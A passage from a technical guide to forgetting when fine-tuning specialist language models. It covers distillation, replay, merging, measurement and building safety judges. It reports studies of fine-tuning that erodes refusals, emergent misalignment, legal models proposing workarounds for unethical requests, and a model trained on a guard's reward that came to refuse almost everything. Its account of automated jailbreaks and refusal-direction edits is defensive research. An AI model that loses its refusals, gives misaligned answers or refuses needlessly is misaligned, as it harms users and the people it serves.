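Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found an even weaker relationship. Across several models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, equivalent to an $R^2$ of about 0.27. They estimated KL from only 100 examples per case, which probably added noise. There were also clear exceptions. When they trained a 1.5B Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, a version with a KL of 3.0 lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while one with a KL of 9.2 lost 11.9. A large KL on the new task is a useful warning, but a model with a small KL may still have lost other abilities.

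The paper agrees that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on one task at a time and measured the average change in its performance on the others, which included mathematics and two tests of safe behaviour. For fine-tuning, they used correct answers from a 70B Llama model.

| Task trained | Method | Change on that task (points) | Average change elsewhere (points) |
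|---|---|---:|---:|
| Following instructions | Fine-tuning | +25.2 | −27.8 |
| Following instructions | Reinforcement learning | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | Fine-tuning | +11.1 | −38.5 |
| General knowledge | Reinforcement learning | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Fine-tuning | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | Reinforcement learning | +60.4 | +0.5 |

The losses from fine-tuning are unusually large, and a lower learning rate would have reduced them. When the researchers tried a lower rate in a related experiment, the model forgot less but never reached the same score on the new task, even with more passes through the data.

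Chen and colleagues also tested whether a developer could get the same protection without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned the starting model on its own correct answers to the training questions, all collected before training, and this still caused severe forgetting. When they instead collected fresh answers from the current model before each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent. A model's answers from before training soon stop being typical of it, so the developer has to keep replacing them.

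### On-policy distillation

While reinforcement learning gives one score to a whole answer, on-policy distillation gives feedback on every token. The model in training is called the student, and a second model, the teacher, judges what the student writes. The method in Thinking Machines' essay works as follows:

1. The student receives a request and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the answer and calculates the probability that it would have given to each token at that point.
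3. The software compares the two models' probabilities. If the student gave a token 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the token receives a penalty of $\ln(0.5/0.05)$, or about 2.3.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely, and the student writes new answers for the next round.

The penalty, averaged over many answers, is the reverse KL between student and teacher. The teacher only scores the answers, which is much faster than generating them. Thinking Machines quotes figures from Qwen's developers, who used 1,800 GPU-hours of on-policy distillation to raise an 8B model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised it to 67.6% with 17,920 GPU-hours.

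To repair forgetting, a developer can use the original model as a teacher for the fine-tuned one. Thinking Machines did this after training Qwen3-8B on a mix of 70% company documents and 30% chat. The fine-tuned model answered requests from a public chat collection, and the original Qwen3-8B judged the answers. This stage used no company documents.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions on company documents (%) | Following instructions (%) |
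|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same, then distilled from the original | 41 | 83 |

Distillation recovered most of the remaining loss in instruction following, and the final score is close enough to the original that the difference could be chance. The score on company questions also rose by 5 points, although the teacher had no information about the company. The student had probably learned some facts that it could not use in its answers until its instruction following improved.

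The experiment is most useful as a test of repairing general abilities, because a team could train on new documents, distil from the original model and repeat both steps as the documents change. The distillation needs only a copy of the original model and a varied set of requests, not replay data from the original developer.

The same repair was less successful in Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation experiments, where it restored only some of the general ability that fine-tuning had damaged. The requests used in the repair may matter here, since the teacher can correct only the abilities that those requests exercise.

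### Self-distillation

The original model can repair old abilities, but it can't teach a skill it never had. Self-distillation gets around this by showing the teacher an expert's answer. The student and the teacher start as the same model, and only the teacher sees the answer:

1. The student reads a question and writes its own response.
2. The teacher reads the same question with the expert's answer next to it, then judges each token of the student's response.
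3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move slowly towards the student's, so that the teacher also improves.

The teacher's output reflects the expert's answer but keeps the model's own style, so the student has to change less. On a task of choosing software commands, Shenfeld and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.68 for the teacher and 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

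They then trained one 7B Qwen model on chemistry questions, software commands and medical questions in turn. The model kept each skill as it learned the next when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill faded once training moved to the next subject.

Self-distillation also taught new facts well. The researchers collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have seen, and generated questions from them. The test included direct questions about a fact and questions that relied on it indirectly, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year.

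| Method | Direct questions, every detail right (%) | Indirect questions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Continued pre-training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| No training, with the right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

The articles totaled only about 200,000 tokens, so the poor result for continued pre-training fits the earlier evidence that small collections need rewriting. Retrieval still did best, but it had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers always supplied the right article.

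Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and 4 times as long. It also depends on the model making good use of the expert's answer. On chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning with a 3B model, but 4 points better at 7B and 7 points better at 14B. The student model also sometimes picked up odd habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it had no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

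### Where self-distillation fails

Much of a reasoning model's strength comes from noticing mistakes in its own working. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five such models on mathematics problems, giving the teacher the full solution to each. All five then scored worse than before on problems from three mathematics competitions. Qwen3-1.7B's average score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while a 7B Olmo model's fell only from 61.2% to 60.4%.

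A teacher that has already seen the solution has little need to check steps. When the student writes "wait" and goes back to check one, the teacher gives that word a low probability, so training discourages it. The trained models wrote shorter answers and expressed doubt less often. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, they did about as well as the original models or better. With a limit above 32,000 tokens, they did worse than the original models, which gained most from checking their work at those limits.

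The researchers also tested whether on-policy distillation itself was to blame. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger Qwen model as the teacher and hid the solution from the teacher, Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When they showed the same teacher the solution, the score fell to 35.0%. Showing only the final answer lowered the score less than showing the full solution.

Self-distillation harms some reasoning models on some tasks, but it can also help. Shenfeld and colleagues used it to train a 7B Olmo reasoning model on medical data that contained no written reasoning, and accuracy rose from 31.2% to 43.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered it to 23.5%. Medical questions may need less backtracking than competition mathematics, so a developer should still test any reasoning model on long problems after this kind of training.

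Training a model on several tasks in turn can also undo earlier gains. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied a version of self-distillation in which the teacher sees feedback on the student's attempt. The model was trained on mathematics, science, software tools and coding, in that order. Self-distillation quickly raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, compared with 44.7% for reinforcement learning. By the end of the sequence, the self-distilled model's scores had fallen to 34.4% in mathematics and 9.9% in tool use. The model trained with reinforcement learning finished above its starting level in every category.

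How fast the teacher followed the student mattered. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model collapsed after the third task and scored close to zero. The student's mistakes entered the teacher, which then taught them back to the student. Refreshing the teacher only once every ten steps worked much better in a test on mathematics alone.

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) trained 1,200 models with different combinations of settings to find out why these results conflict. Learning improved as the teacher followed the student more quickly, then got worse beyond a point that depended on the task and the model. Two groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about a moving teacher by choosing different speeds.

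The experiments also included tasks that contradicted what the model already did, such as arithmetic in base nine. The student's own attempts were less useful there because they kept following the old rule. Having the teacher write the answers improved learning considerably and had almost no effect on general benchmark scores. Ordinary fine-tuning still produced the most learning on most tasks, but it reduced general ability more than most forms of self-distillation did for the same amount of learning. Ordinary fine-tuning may be the better choice if general ability doesn't matter much.

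### Merging after training

Merging is attractive because it needs no further training. A developer can combine the specialist with the model it came from and hope to keep the best of both:

$$W = (1-a)\,W_{\text{original}} + a\,W_{\text{specialist}}$$

The merged model is the specialist when $a$ is 1 and the original when $a$ is 0. Merging helped AstroSage-8B recover much of its general ability, though not all of its instruction following.

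In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested merging on models they had trained further on legal or German text without replay. At 12B, the merged model kept more of the new knowledge than the model trained with their own replay method, but it had also forgotten substantially more. A different value of $a$ would have brought the merged model closer to the original, but it would have lost some specialist knowledge.

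Merging is unreliable because the formula doesn't account for the abilities the developer wants to keep. Halving every change to the weights doesn't necessarily halve the damage to them, and it may weaken the new skill more than it reduces the forgetting. But a developer can make and test several merges in an afternoon and discard any that don't help.

### Choosing replay during training

A model trained on German law may lose its ability to code long before it forgets basic science, but a fixed share of replay covers both equally. Thede and colleagues designed Replay on Demand to choose general text based on what the model is currently forgetting.

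Before training, the developer makes a reference model by training a copy of the original on the specialist text alone. At each step, the software collects twice as many passages as it needs, half specialist and half general, and gives each passage $x$ a score:

$$\text{score}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{current loss}-\text{loss of the reference model} & \text{for specialist text}\\ \text{current loss}-\text{loss of the original model} & \text{for general text}\end{cases}$$

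A high score means that the model still has a lot to learn from a specialist passage or has forgotten a lot about a general one. The software trains on the half of the passages with the highest scores. Suppose the current loss on a legal passage is 2.4 and the reference model reaches 2.1, giving a score of 0.3. If the loss on a passage of computer code has risen from 1.2 to 1.6, its score is 0.4, so it ranks above the legal passage. At the start of training, the model has forgotten nothing and every general passage scores zero, so it trains almost entirely on specialist text. It replays more general passages as it begins to forget them.

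For a 12B model trained on legal text, Replay on Demand matched a fixed 10% replay share on specialist learning and caused less forgetting. General loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and scores on general tests fell by an average of 4.9 points instead of 6.7. With German text, the method automatically settled on about 24% replay and concentrated it on the kinds of text the model was forgetting most.

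The researchers had the original pre-training data for that model. For Qwen3.5, they had to use data from the other model family, and the method's advantage on general tests was smaller. They suggest that the borrowed text did not reflect the tested abilities well. The method also needs extra computation to train the reference model and score twice as many passages. This could still take less computation than training several models to find a good fixed share, but a fixed share is probably good enough for a small fine-tuning project.

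### An order in which to try the remedies

These studies used different models and tests, so they can't establish a single best remedy. It makes sense to start with changes that need few extra resources and add more demanding ones only if important abilities are still getting worse.

1. Decide which abilities the specialist needs and test them before training.

2. Start with a moderate learning rate and stop when the new skill stops improving. If the model can't learn the task without heavy losses elsewhere, try a larger starting model. Use LoRA if memory is short, but don't count on it to prevent forgetting.

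3. Add replay with a KL penalty, using the original pre-training data if it's available and text generated by the model if it isn't. Include chat requests if the specialist has to follow instructions. Try a few values of $\lambda$, since a high value protects more but can slow learning.

4. Merge the result with the original model at several values of $a$. This takes so little time that it's worth trying before any further training, as long as the developer tests both the old and the new abilities.

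5. If the model still follows instructions badly, distil from the original model on a varied set of general requests. Check the specialist skill afterwards, because the teacher doesn't have it.

6. If fine-tuning itself keeps causing the damage, change how the model learns the task. Use reinforcement learning when software can check the answers. When only expert answers are available, self-distillation is worth trying with a model of about 7B or more, but a reasoning model needs extra testing on long problems.

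7. Consider Replay on Demand for a large continued pre-training run, where the savings from a better mix could cover the cost of the reference model.

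## Measuring what was gained and what was lost

Many studies of forgetting compare a model's average test score before and after training. This comparison can miss a lot of damage, because a model can forget some answers and learn others while its average barely changes. Learning a new fact about kidney stones doesn't offset the danger of forgetting how two drugs interact. Average scores on knowledge tests also don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

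### Counting lost and gained answers

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, ask a model the same questions before and after training and compare the answers one by one. For $N$ questions, the shares lost and gained are

$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0]\qquad G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1]$$

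Here $a_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each. A model gets 800 right before training and 700 after, so its accuracy falls by 10 percentage points. If it went from right to wrong on 150 questions and from wrong to right on 50, raw forgetting is 15% and raw gain is 5%.

Some of these changes are luck. A model may guess correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards without having forgotten anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that the model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. With four options, a guess fails three times in four, so 200 wrong answers imply about 67 lucky ones. In general, if $\bar a$ is the share of questions answered correctly, the share answered correctly by luck is $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$. A loss due to chance needs a lucky answer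 before training and a wrong answer after it:

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})=\frac{0.2}{3}\times 0.3=0.02$$

The formula for chance gains swaps the two roles and gives the same 2%, so adjusted forgetting is 13% and the adjusted gain is 3%. Excluding lucky guesses, the model answered about 73% of the questions correctly before training, so it lost more than a sixth of those correct answers. If the chance estimate exceeds the measured change, the adjusted result is set to zero.

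The correction also assumes that guesses before and after training are independent, and that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other correct answer to be wrong later. In practice, a model probably guesses on many of the same hard questions both times. In the example, the model guessed on about 267 questions before training. If it still knew none of the answers afterwards and made fresh guesses, chance alone would produce about 50 losses and 50 gains, which would explain all the gains. A developer can roughly estimate this noise by running the whole test twice on the original model and counting how many answers change.

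### What coding and mathematics specialists lost

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 combinations of model and training. They used 12 public multiple-choice benchmarks covering close to 100 subjects, and asked the models to reason before answering. For base models, the prompts also included worked examples to show how to present an answer.

The table gives adjusted results for 7B models from the Qwen2.5 family, each compared with the model it was trained from.

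| Training | Resulting model | Lost (%) | Gained (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Continued pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Reasoning training from a base model | R1 Distill Qwen | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| Reasoning training after instruction tuning, little data | s1.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
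| The same, much data from several fields | OpenThinker3 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| The same, much data, mainly code | Nemotron Code Reasoning | 17.7 | 6.7 |

The coding specialist's losses and gains nearly cancel out, so its average would show little change. Across four sizes, from 3B to 32B, the coding models lost between 6.4% and 8.0%, with no steady trend. But the larger models started with more knowledge, and the loss as a share of each model's original knowledge fell from about 13% at 3B to 9% at 32B.

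The mathematics specialist lost the most in the liberal arts, which included history, law and philosophy. It lost 20.0% of those questions and gained 1.6%. It also lost 7.5% of the mathematics questions and gained 4.3%. Training on more mathematics is unlikely to make a model forget it, so part of this loss probably comes from how the model answered the questions.

Instruction tuning mainly helped with mathematics, where the 7B model gained 19.0% and lost 4.2%. Its largest loss was 16.5% in "culture", a category with only two sets of questions, on sports and film recommendations. Reasoning training from a base model produced larger gains in mathematics and logic.

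Training on a mix of subjects seemed to do less damage than training on one, but the models compared were finished models from different developers and differed in more than their training data. Harmon and colleagues found no single factor that explained the results of large-scale reasoning training. They also note that widely used models had forgotten much less than earlier experiments on forgetting would suggest. This may be because developers don't release the versions that forget the most.

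### Lost knowledge and knowledge that is harder to elicit

A model that answers wrongly after training may still have the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues asked a coding model who had been president of the United States, it could give an answer followed by code, or put the answer inside the code, which made the answer hard for the scoring software to find. The coding models appeared to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt contained no worked examples, but much less when it did.

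Other specialist models had similar problems. The OpenCodeReasoner models sometimes replied with a number when told to give an option's letter. Qwen2.5-Math Instruct sometimes produced random text in several languages, and it lost 21.4% of the questions compared with its mathematics base model. These failures show weaker instruction following, so the lost questions don't measure how much knowledge the models lost.

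To check whether lost knowledge is still in the specialist, a developer can retest it on questions it answered correctly before training but not after. The retest can add worked examples or use software that forces the model to choose an option. Some correct answers will be luck, since a model guessing at random has a 68% chance of answering a four-option question correctly at least once in four tries. The developer should therefore also retest questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. If the model answers 60% of the first group correctly with a better prompt, but only 30% of the second, much of the lost knowledge is probably still in the model.

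Users get the same wrong answer whether a model has lost the knowledge or just fails to use it, so the distinction matters most when choosing a repair. If the model still has the knowledge, as the unmerged AstroSage-8B did, a better prompt or some instruction tuning may be enough. If not, the developer has to retrain the model on it or supply it through retrieval.

### When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

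Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that later training could weaken this behaviour even when the training data was harmless. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through the Alpaca instructions, then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the most harmful score rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Training on Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a slightly smaller effect.

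The loss of safety varies widely, even between near-identical training runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) saved 150 versions of two small models during training on Alpaca and Dolly, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. Each run used one of five random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Safety got worse in every setting, but after four passes through Dolly, the share of unsafe requests a 1B Llama model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. A developer who trained two versions and kept the safer one could easily mistake a difference caused by the seed for the effect of a successful remedy.

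Fraser and colleagues also had the Llama model answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. This did far less harm than training on the original answers. This result fits the earlier evidence that a model forgets more when it trains on text it would not have written.

Later results are more mixed. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety experiments use arbitrary training settings, whereas real developers train until the model does its task well. They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA, mostly on tasks with checkable answers, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe questions. Safety generally got worse during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. By the fifth pass, when task accuracy was usually highest, both 8B models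 were about as safe as before training. The 1B Llama model was less safe than before, and the 4B Qwen model, which had started out fairly unsafe, was safer.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One of its models was Llama 3.1 8B, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues had also trained on GSM8K with LoRA. The two papers reach different conclusions about nearly the same case, so a developer can't rely on either to predict whether a new specialist will be safe.

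Scoring methods can also make a fine-tuned model look less safe than it is. After training on multiple-choice science questions, one 4B Qwen model replied to many unsafe questions with just one letter. Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone do harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether answers make sense before measuring their safety.

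### Specialists compared with their starting models

Medical models provide a more direct test, because researchers can compare them with their general counterparts. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Of 14 medical models, seven broke medical ethics rules less often than their general counterparts. On average, the medical models' violation rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p=0.451$).

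Medical training still had an effect. Both UltraMedical models became safer, while Meditron3 and OpenBioLLM became less safe. MedGemma got worse at 4B and better at 27B. Some models also had limited room to get worse, because many of the specialists were built from Llama models, which broke the rules on 80.7% of the instructions on average.

A specialist model may also refuse obvious crimes but help with misconduct in its own field. Law and finance specialists got some of the lowest scores on *TRIDENT* (2025), a safety test for finance, medicine and law. Legal models often treated unethical requests as questions from a client and suggested workarounds. General models from the same families might have done badly too, so a developer has to test the starting model on the same requests to tell whether fine-tuning made it less safe.

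### Whether the ability to refuse survives

Refusals can be suppressed in much the same way as knowledge. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looked for what remained of them inside specialists. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference:

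$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding this "refusal direction" to the model's internal vectors makes it refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The researchers took $r$ from the original Llama-2-7b-Chat and used it to change one layer of a version fine-tuned on medical text:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,r r^{\top}W$$

The change replaces the layer's output $h=Wx$ with $h+\alpha\,(r^{\top}h)\,r$. This amplifies the part of the output that lies along the refusal direction $r$, with $\alpha$ setting the strength. An automated attack that searches for text to make a model comply succeeded against the medical model in 31% of cases before the change and 4% after it.

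The repair involved no further training, so the medical model had probably kept much of what it needed to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the path from recognising a harmful request to refusing it. The medical model had also refused every plain harmful request before the repair, so a developer who tested only those would have found nothing wrong.

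### Misbehaviour beyond the training topic

A model with weaker refusals helps users who ask for something harmful. Training can also make a model behave badly when nobody has asked it to. Betley and colleagues named this effect "emergent misalignment" in 2025. Fraser and colleagues report that Betley's team fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and that it then misbehaved in response to many unrelated questions.

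Later experiments found the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models built to show emergent misalignment, one each for medicine, finance and sports. Each model answered 168 prompts from outside its subject, eight times per prompt, for a total of 1,344 answers per model. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. Since these models were built to misbehave, the figures are weak evidence about the effects of ordinary medical or financial training.

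Misalignment may not require malicious training data, however. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that misalignment research needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on two datasets of unusual but harmless preferences, one about aesthetic taste and the other about scatological taste. Each model gave 150 answers to each of eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how well they fitted acceptable behaviour. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment.

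By this measure, 5.88% of the coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences and 4.52% after training on scatological ones. Another study found 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. These rates are low enough that a few scoring mistakes could affect the comparison. Nearly a quarter of the aesthetic model's answers also failed the coherence test, so the training probably damaged more than the model's values.

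Narrow training can misalign a model's answers more on some questions than on others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to a test question would be after narrow training from the model's internal response to that question before training. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none clearly improved behaviour at the same level of success on the training task.

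In an ordinary specialist model, problems are most likely to come from bad advice hidden in the training data. A bank that trains a model on old customer emails may include years of pushy or misleading sales messages. Removing these is sensible even if the model will never write to customers, because they may also affect its behavior outside sales.

### A test list for a new specialist

Every test should compare the specialist with the model it was trained from. If that was a base model, the developer should also test the instruction-tuned general model from the same family, because a base model may never have learned to refuse requests. All the models should answer the same questions, with a prompt suited to each model. Saving every answer lets the developer count losses and gains separately.

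| Ability | What to test | What would be a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | New cases from the real work, marked by experts | The gain disappears when the starting model gets a better prompt |
| Reasoning | Problems with several steps, inside and outside the field | The specialist recalls more facts but solves fewer problems |
| Instruction following | Requests for a set length, format or language | Correct content in a form that users or software can't use |
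| Calibration | The model's stated confidence against its accuracy | High confidence in wrong answers |
| Refusals | Harmful requests, general and from the field, plus harmless ones that look similar | More harmful answers or more needless refusals |
| Wider conduct | Open-ended questions unrelated to the field | Hostile, deceptive or reckless answers that the starting model doesn't give |
| Contamination | Test questions that also appear in the training data | A large lead on public tests but not on new questions |

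Refusal tests need harmless requests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score. When Nakao and Takemoto gave some unsafe models prompts with an added reminder to behave responsibly, MedGemma 4B refused 96.3% of harmless instructions, up from 7.0%. The developer should also include attempts to get around refusals, since the weakness in the medical Llama model would not have shown up with plain requests alone.

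Rare misbehaviour takes many answers to find. If 5% of a model's answers are misaligned, a developer who reads 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no problem. Results can also differ between training runs, so it's worth training with several random seeds if the budget allows. Otherwise, the developer should at least repeat the tests on the version that users will get, with the settings they will use.

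A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. To measure this, a developer can sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b|$$

where group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ answers. If 100 answers have an average confidence of 90% but only 70 are right, that group has a gap of 20 points. Specialist training can raise accuracy and still make this gap wider, which is dangerous if staff check only the answers that the model seems unsure about.

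Contamination is harder to rule out. A developer can search the specialist's training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses reworded questions, and the general model's original data is usually unavailable. As a further check, experts can write new questions about the same facts, at the same level of difficulty. If the specialist leads its starting model by 10 points on the public test but by only 2 on the new one, most of the 10-point lead probably came from familiarity with the public test.

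## Training a narrow judge of output safety

If a specialist model no longer refuses some harmful requests, its developer can add a separate safety judge to check its outputs. Building the judge is also a small specialisation project, in which the developer writes a safety policy, decides what input the judge will receive, collects and labels cases, fine-tunes a model on them, and sets the threshold for flagging an output.

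### Writing the safety policy

In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built a guard model for Meta around a list of harm categories, with guidelines for what text is acceptable in each. The drug category covers text that encourages or helps people to make, sell or take drugs illegally, so explaining how a drug works can still be acceptable.

Writing the guidelines takes most of the effort. Suppose a hospital wants a judge for a chatbot that answers patients' questions. A rule against "dangerous medical advice" is too vague to apply consistently, so the guidelines could instead prohibit telling patients to stop or change a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor or pharmacist. That rule is much easier to apply, but it still needs decisions on hard cases, such as an answer that only repeats the dose printed on the packet.

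A simple way to find vague rules is to have several people label the same hundred outputs and discuss the ones they disagree on. They will usually disagree on many. For *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 exchanges with a chatbot. The labelers' agreement was 0.72 on whether the chatbot had refused, but only 0.50 on whether its answer was harmful, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

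### Deciding what the judge reads

A judge can check the user's request, the model's output or both. Checking the request can stop a harmful answer before the model writes it. But an innocent-looking request can lead to a harmful answer, and the model may safely refuse a harmful request. Labels also differ more between test sets for requests than for outputs. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models, suggests this is because some test makers want to block doubtful requests, while others let them through and trust the model to answer safely.

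A safety judge usually needs to see the request as well as the output. For example, "Yes, up to eight a day" may be good advice if the user asked about glasses of water, but deadly if they asked about tablets.

It also helps if the judge reports whether the model refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so they have the same harm label. The Qwen Team ran into this problem when it used reinforcement learning to train a 4B chat model, rewarding every answer that its guard model labelled safe. On a test made up mostly of harmful requests, the chat model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing, the rate was only 5.3%, and WildGuard, the guard model that Rao and colleagues built, still rated 98.1% of the answers safe. A large Qwen model rated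 only 86.5% of them safe, so the result depends heavily on which model judges the answers.

### Collecting and labelling cases

Unsafe outputs are hard to collect because most chat models refuse to write them. The Qwen Team generated them with a base model, which has not been trained to refuse. Rao and colleagues told several chat models to comply with each request and then to refuse it, which produced both compliant answers and refusals to the same requests.

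Safe examples need as much care as unsafe ones. If every unsafe example contains the word "make" and no safe one does, the judge may learn to flag the word. The Qwen Team therefore wrote pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". Rao and colleagues collected tricks that users had tried on chatbots, such as wrapping a request in a story, and applied them to both harmless and harmful requests. Otherwise, the judge could have learned to treat any story as an attack.

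Experts can label thousands of cases, but larger datasets usually rely on labels from another model. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 for much of their data and had people check 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the human labellers on 95% of refusals and 92% of harmful requests. It agreed on only 82% of harmful answers, which are the labels that matter most for a judge of outputs.

### Choosing and training the model

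The judge may have to check every output, so developers usually start from a small model. They train it by ordinary instruction tuning, where the prompt contains the safety policy and the conversation, and the target response is the verdict.

Forgetting matters less for a safety judge than for most specialist models, but the judge still needs enough general knowledge to recognise a harm. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may judge wrongly when a case depends on something outside its training data, and that it may write unsafe text if someone uses it as a chatbot.

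Fine-tuning an existing guard model instead of a general one can reduce the amount of labelled data needed. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and the general model it was built from on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot requests with its own definition of harm. Llama Guard needed only 20% of the training data to match the general model trained on all of it.

### Why most alarms may be false

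Three measures describe a judge's mistakes. Recall is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, precision is the share of flagged outputs that really are harmful, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}\qquad \text{false-positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

$TP$ are the harmful outputs that the judge flags, and $FN$ are the harmful outputs it misses. $FP$ are the harmless outputs it flags, and $TN$ are the harmless outputs it passes.

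Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million outputs, the judge flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision is 900/10,890, or 8.3%, so more than nine in ten flags are false, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all outputs correctly.

Test sets hide this problem because they contain far more harmful cases than real use does. If half the cases were harmful, the same judge would have a precision of 98.9%. For any share of harmful outputs $\pi$, recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$,

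$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Most published results use the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. This judge's F1 would be 94% on the balanced test and 15% in real use. F1 can rank judges on the same test, but a developer needs the false-positive rate on ordinary outputs to predict the number of false alarms.

The effect of a false alarm depends on how flagged answers are handled. If the judge blocks them, 9,990 harmless answers never reach users. If staff spend a minute reviewing each one, the 10,890 flagged answers take about 180 hours.

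### Setting the threshold

A judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" also gives each word a probability. Llama Guard's verdict begins with one of these words, so a developer can read the probability of "unsafe" and choose the threshold for flagging an output. If that probability is 0.3, the output passes at a threshold of 0.5 but is flagged at 0.2. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe outputs but also flags more safe ones.

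The developer should choose the threshold on labelled cases that the judge hasn't trained on, then measure the result on a separate test set. There is no particular reason to use 0.5, since fine-tuning can leave the judge's probabilities badly calibrated. Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless cases. If the true rate is 1%, a test on 1,000 harmless cases will produce about 10 false alarms on average, but could easily produce 5 or 16. Ordinary outputs from the live system are a good source of these cases, because nearly all of them are harmless.

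### Adding a slower second judge

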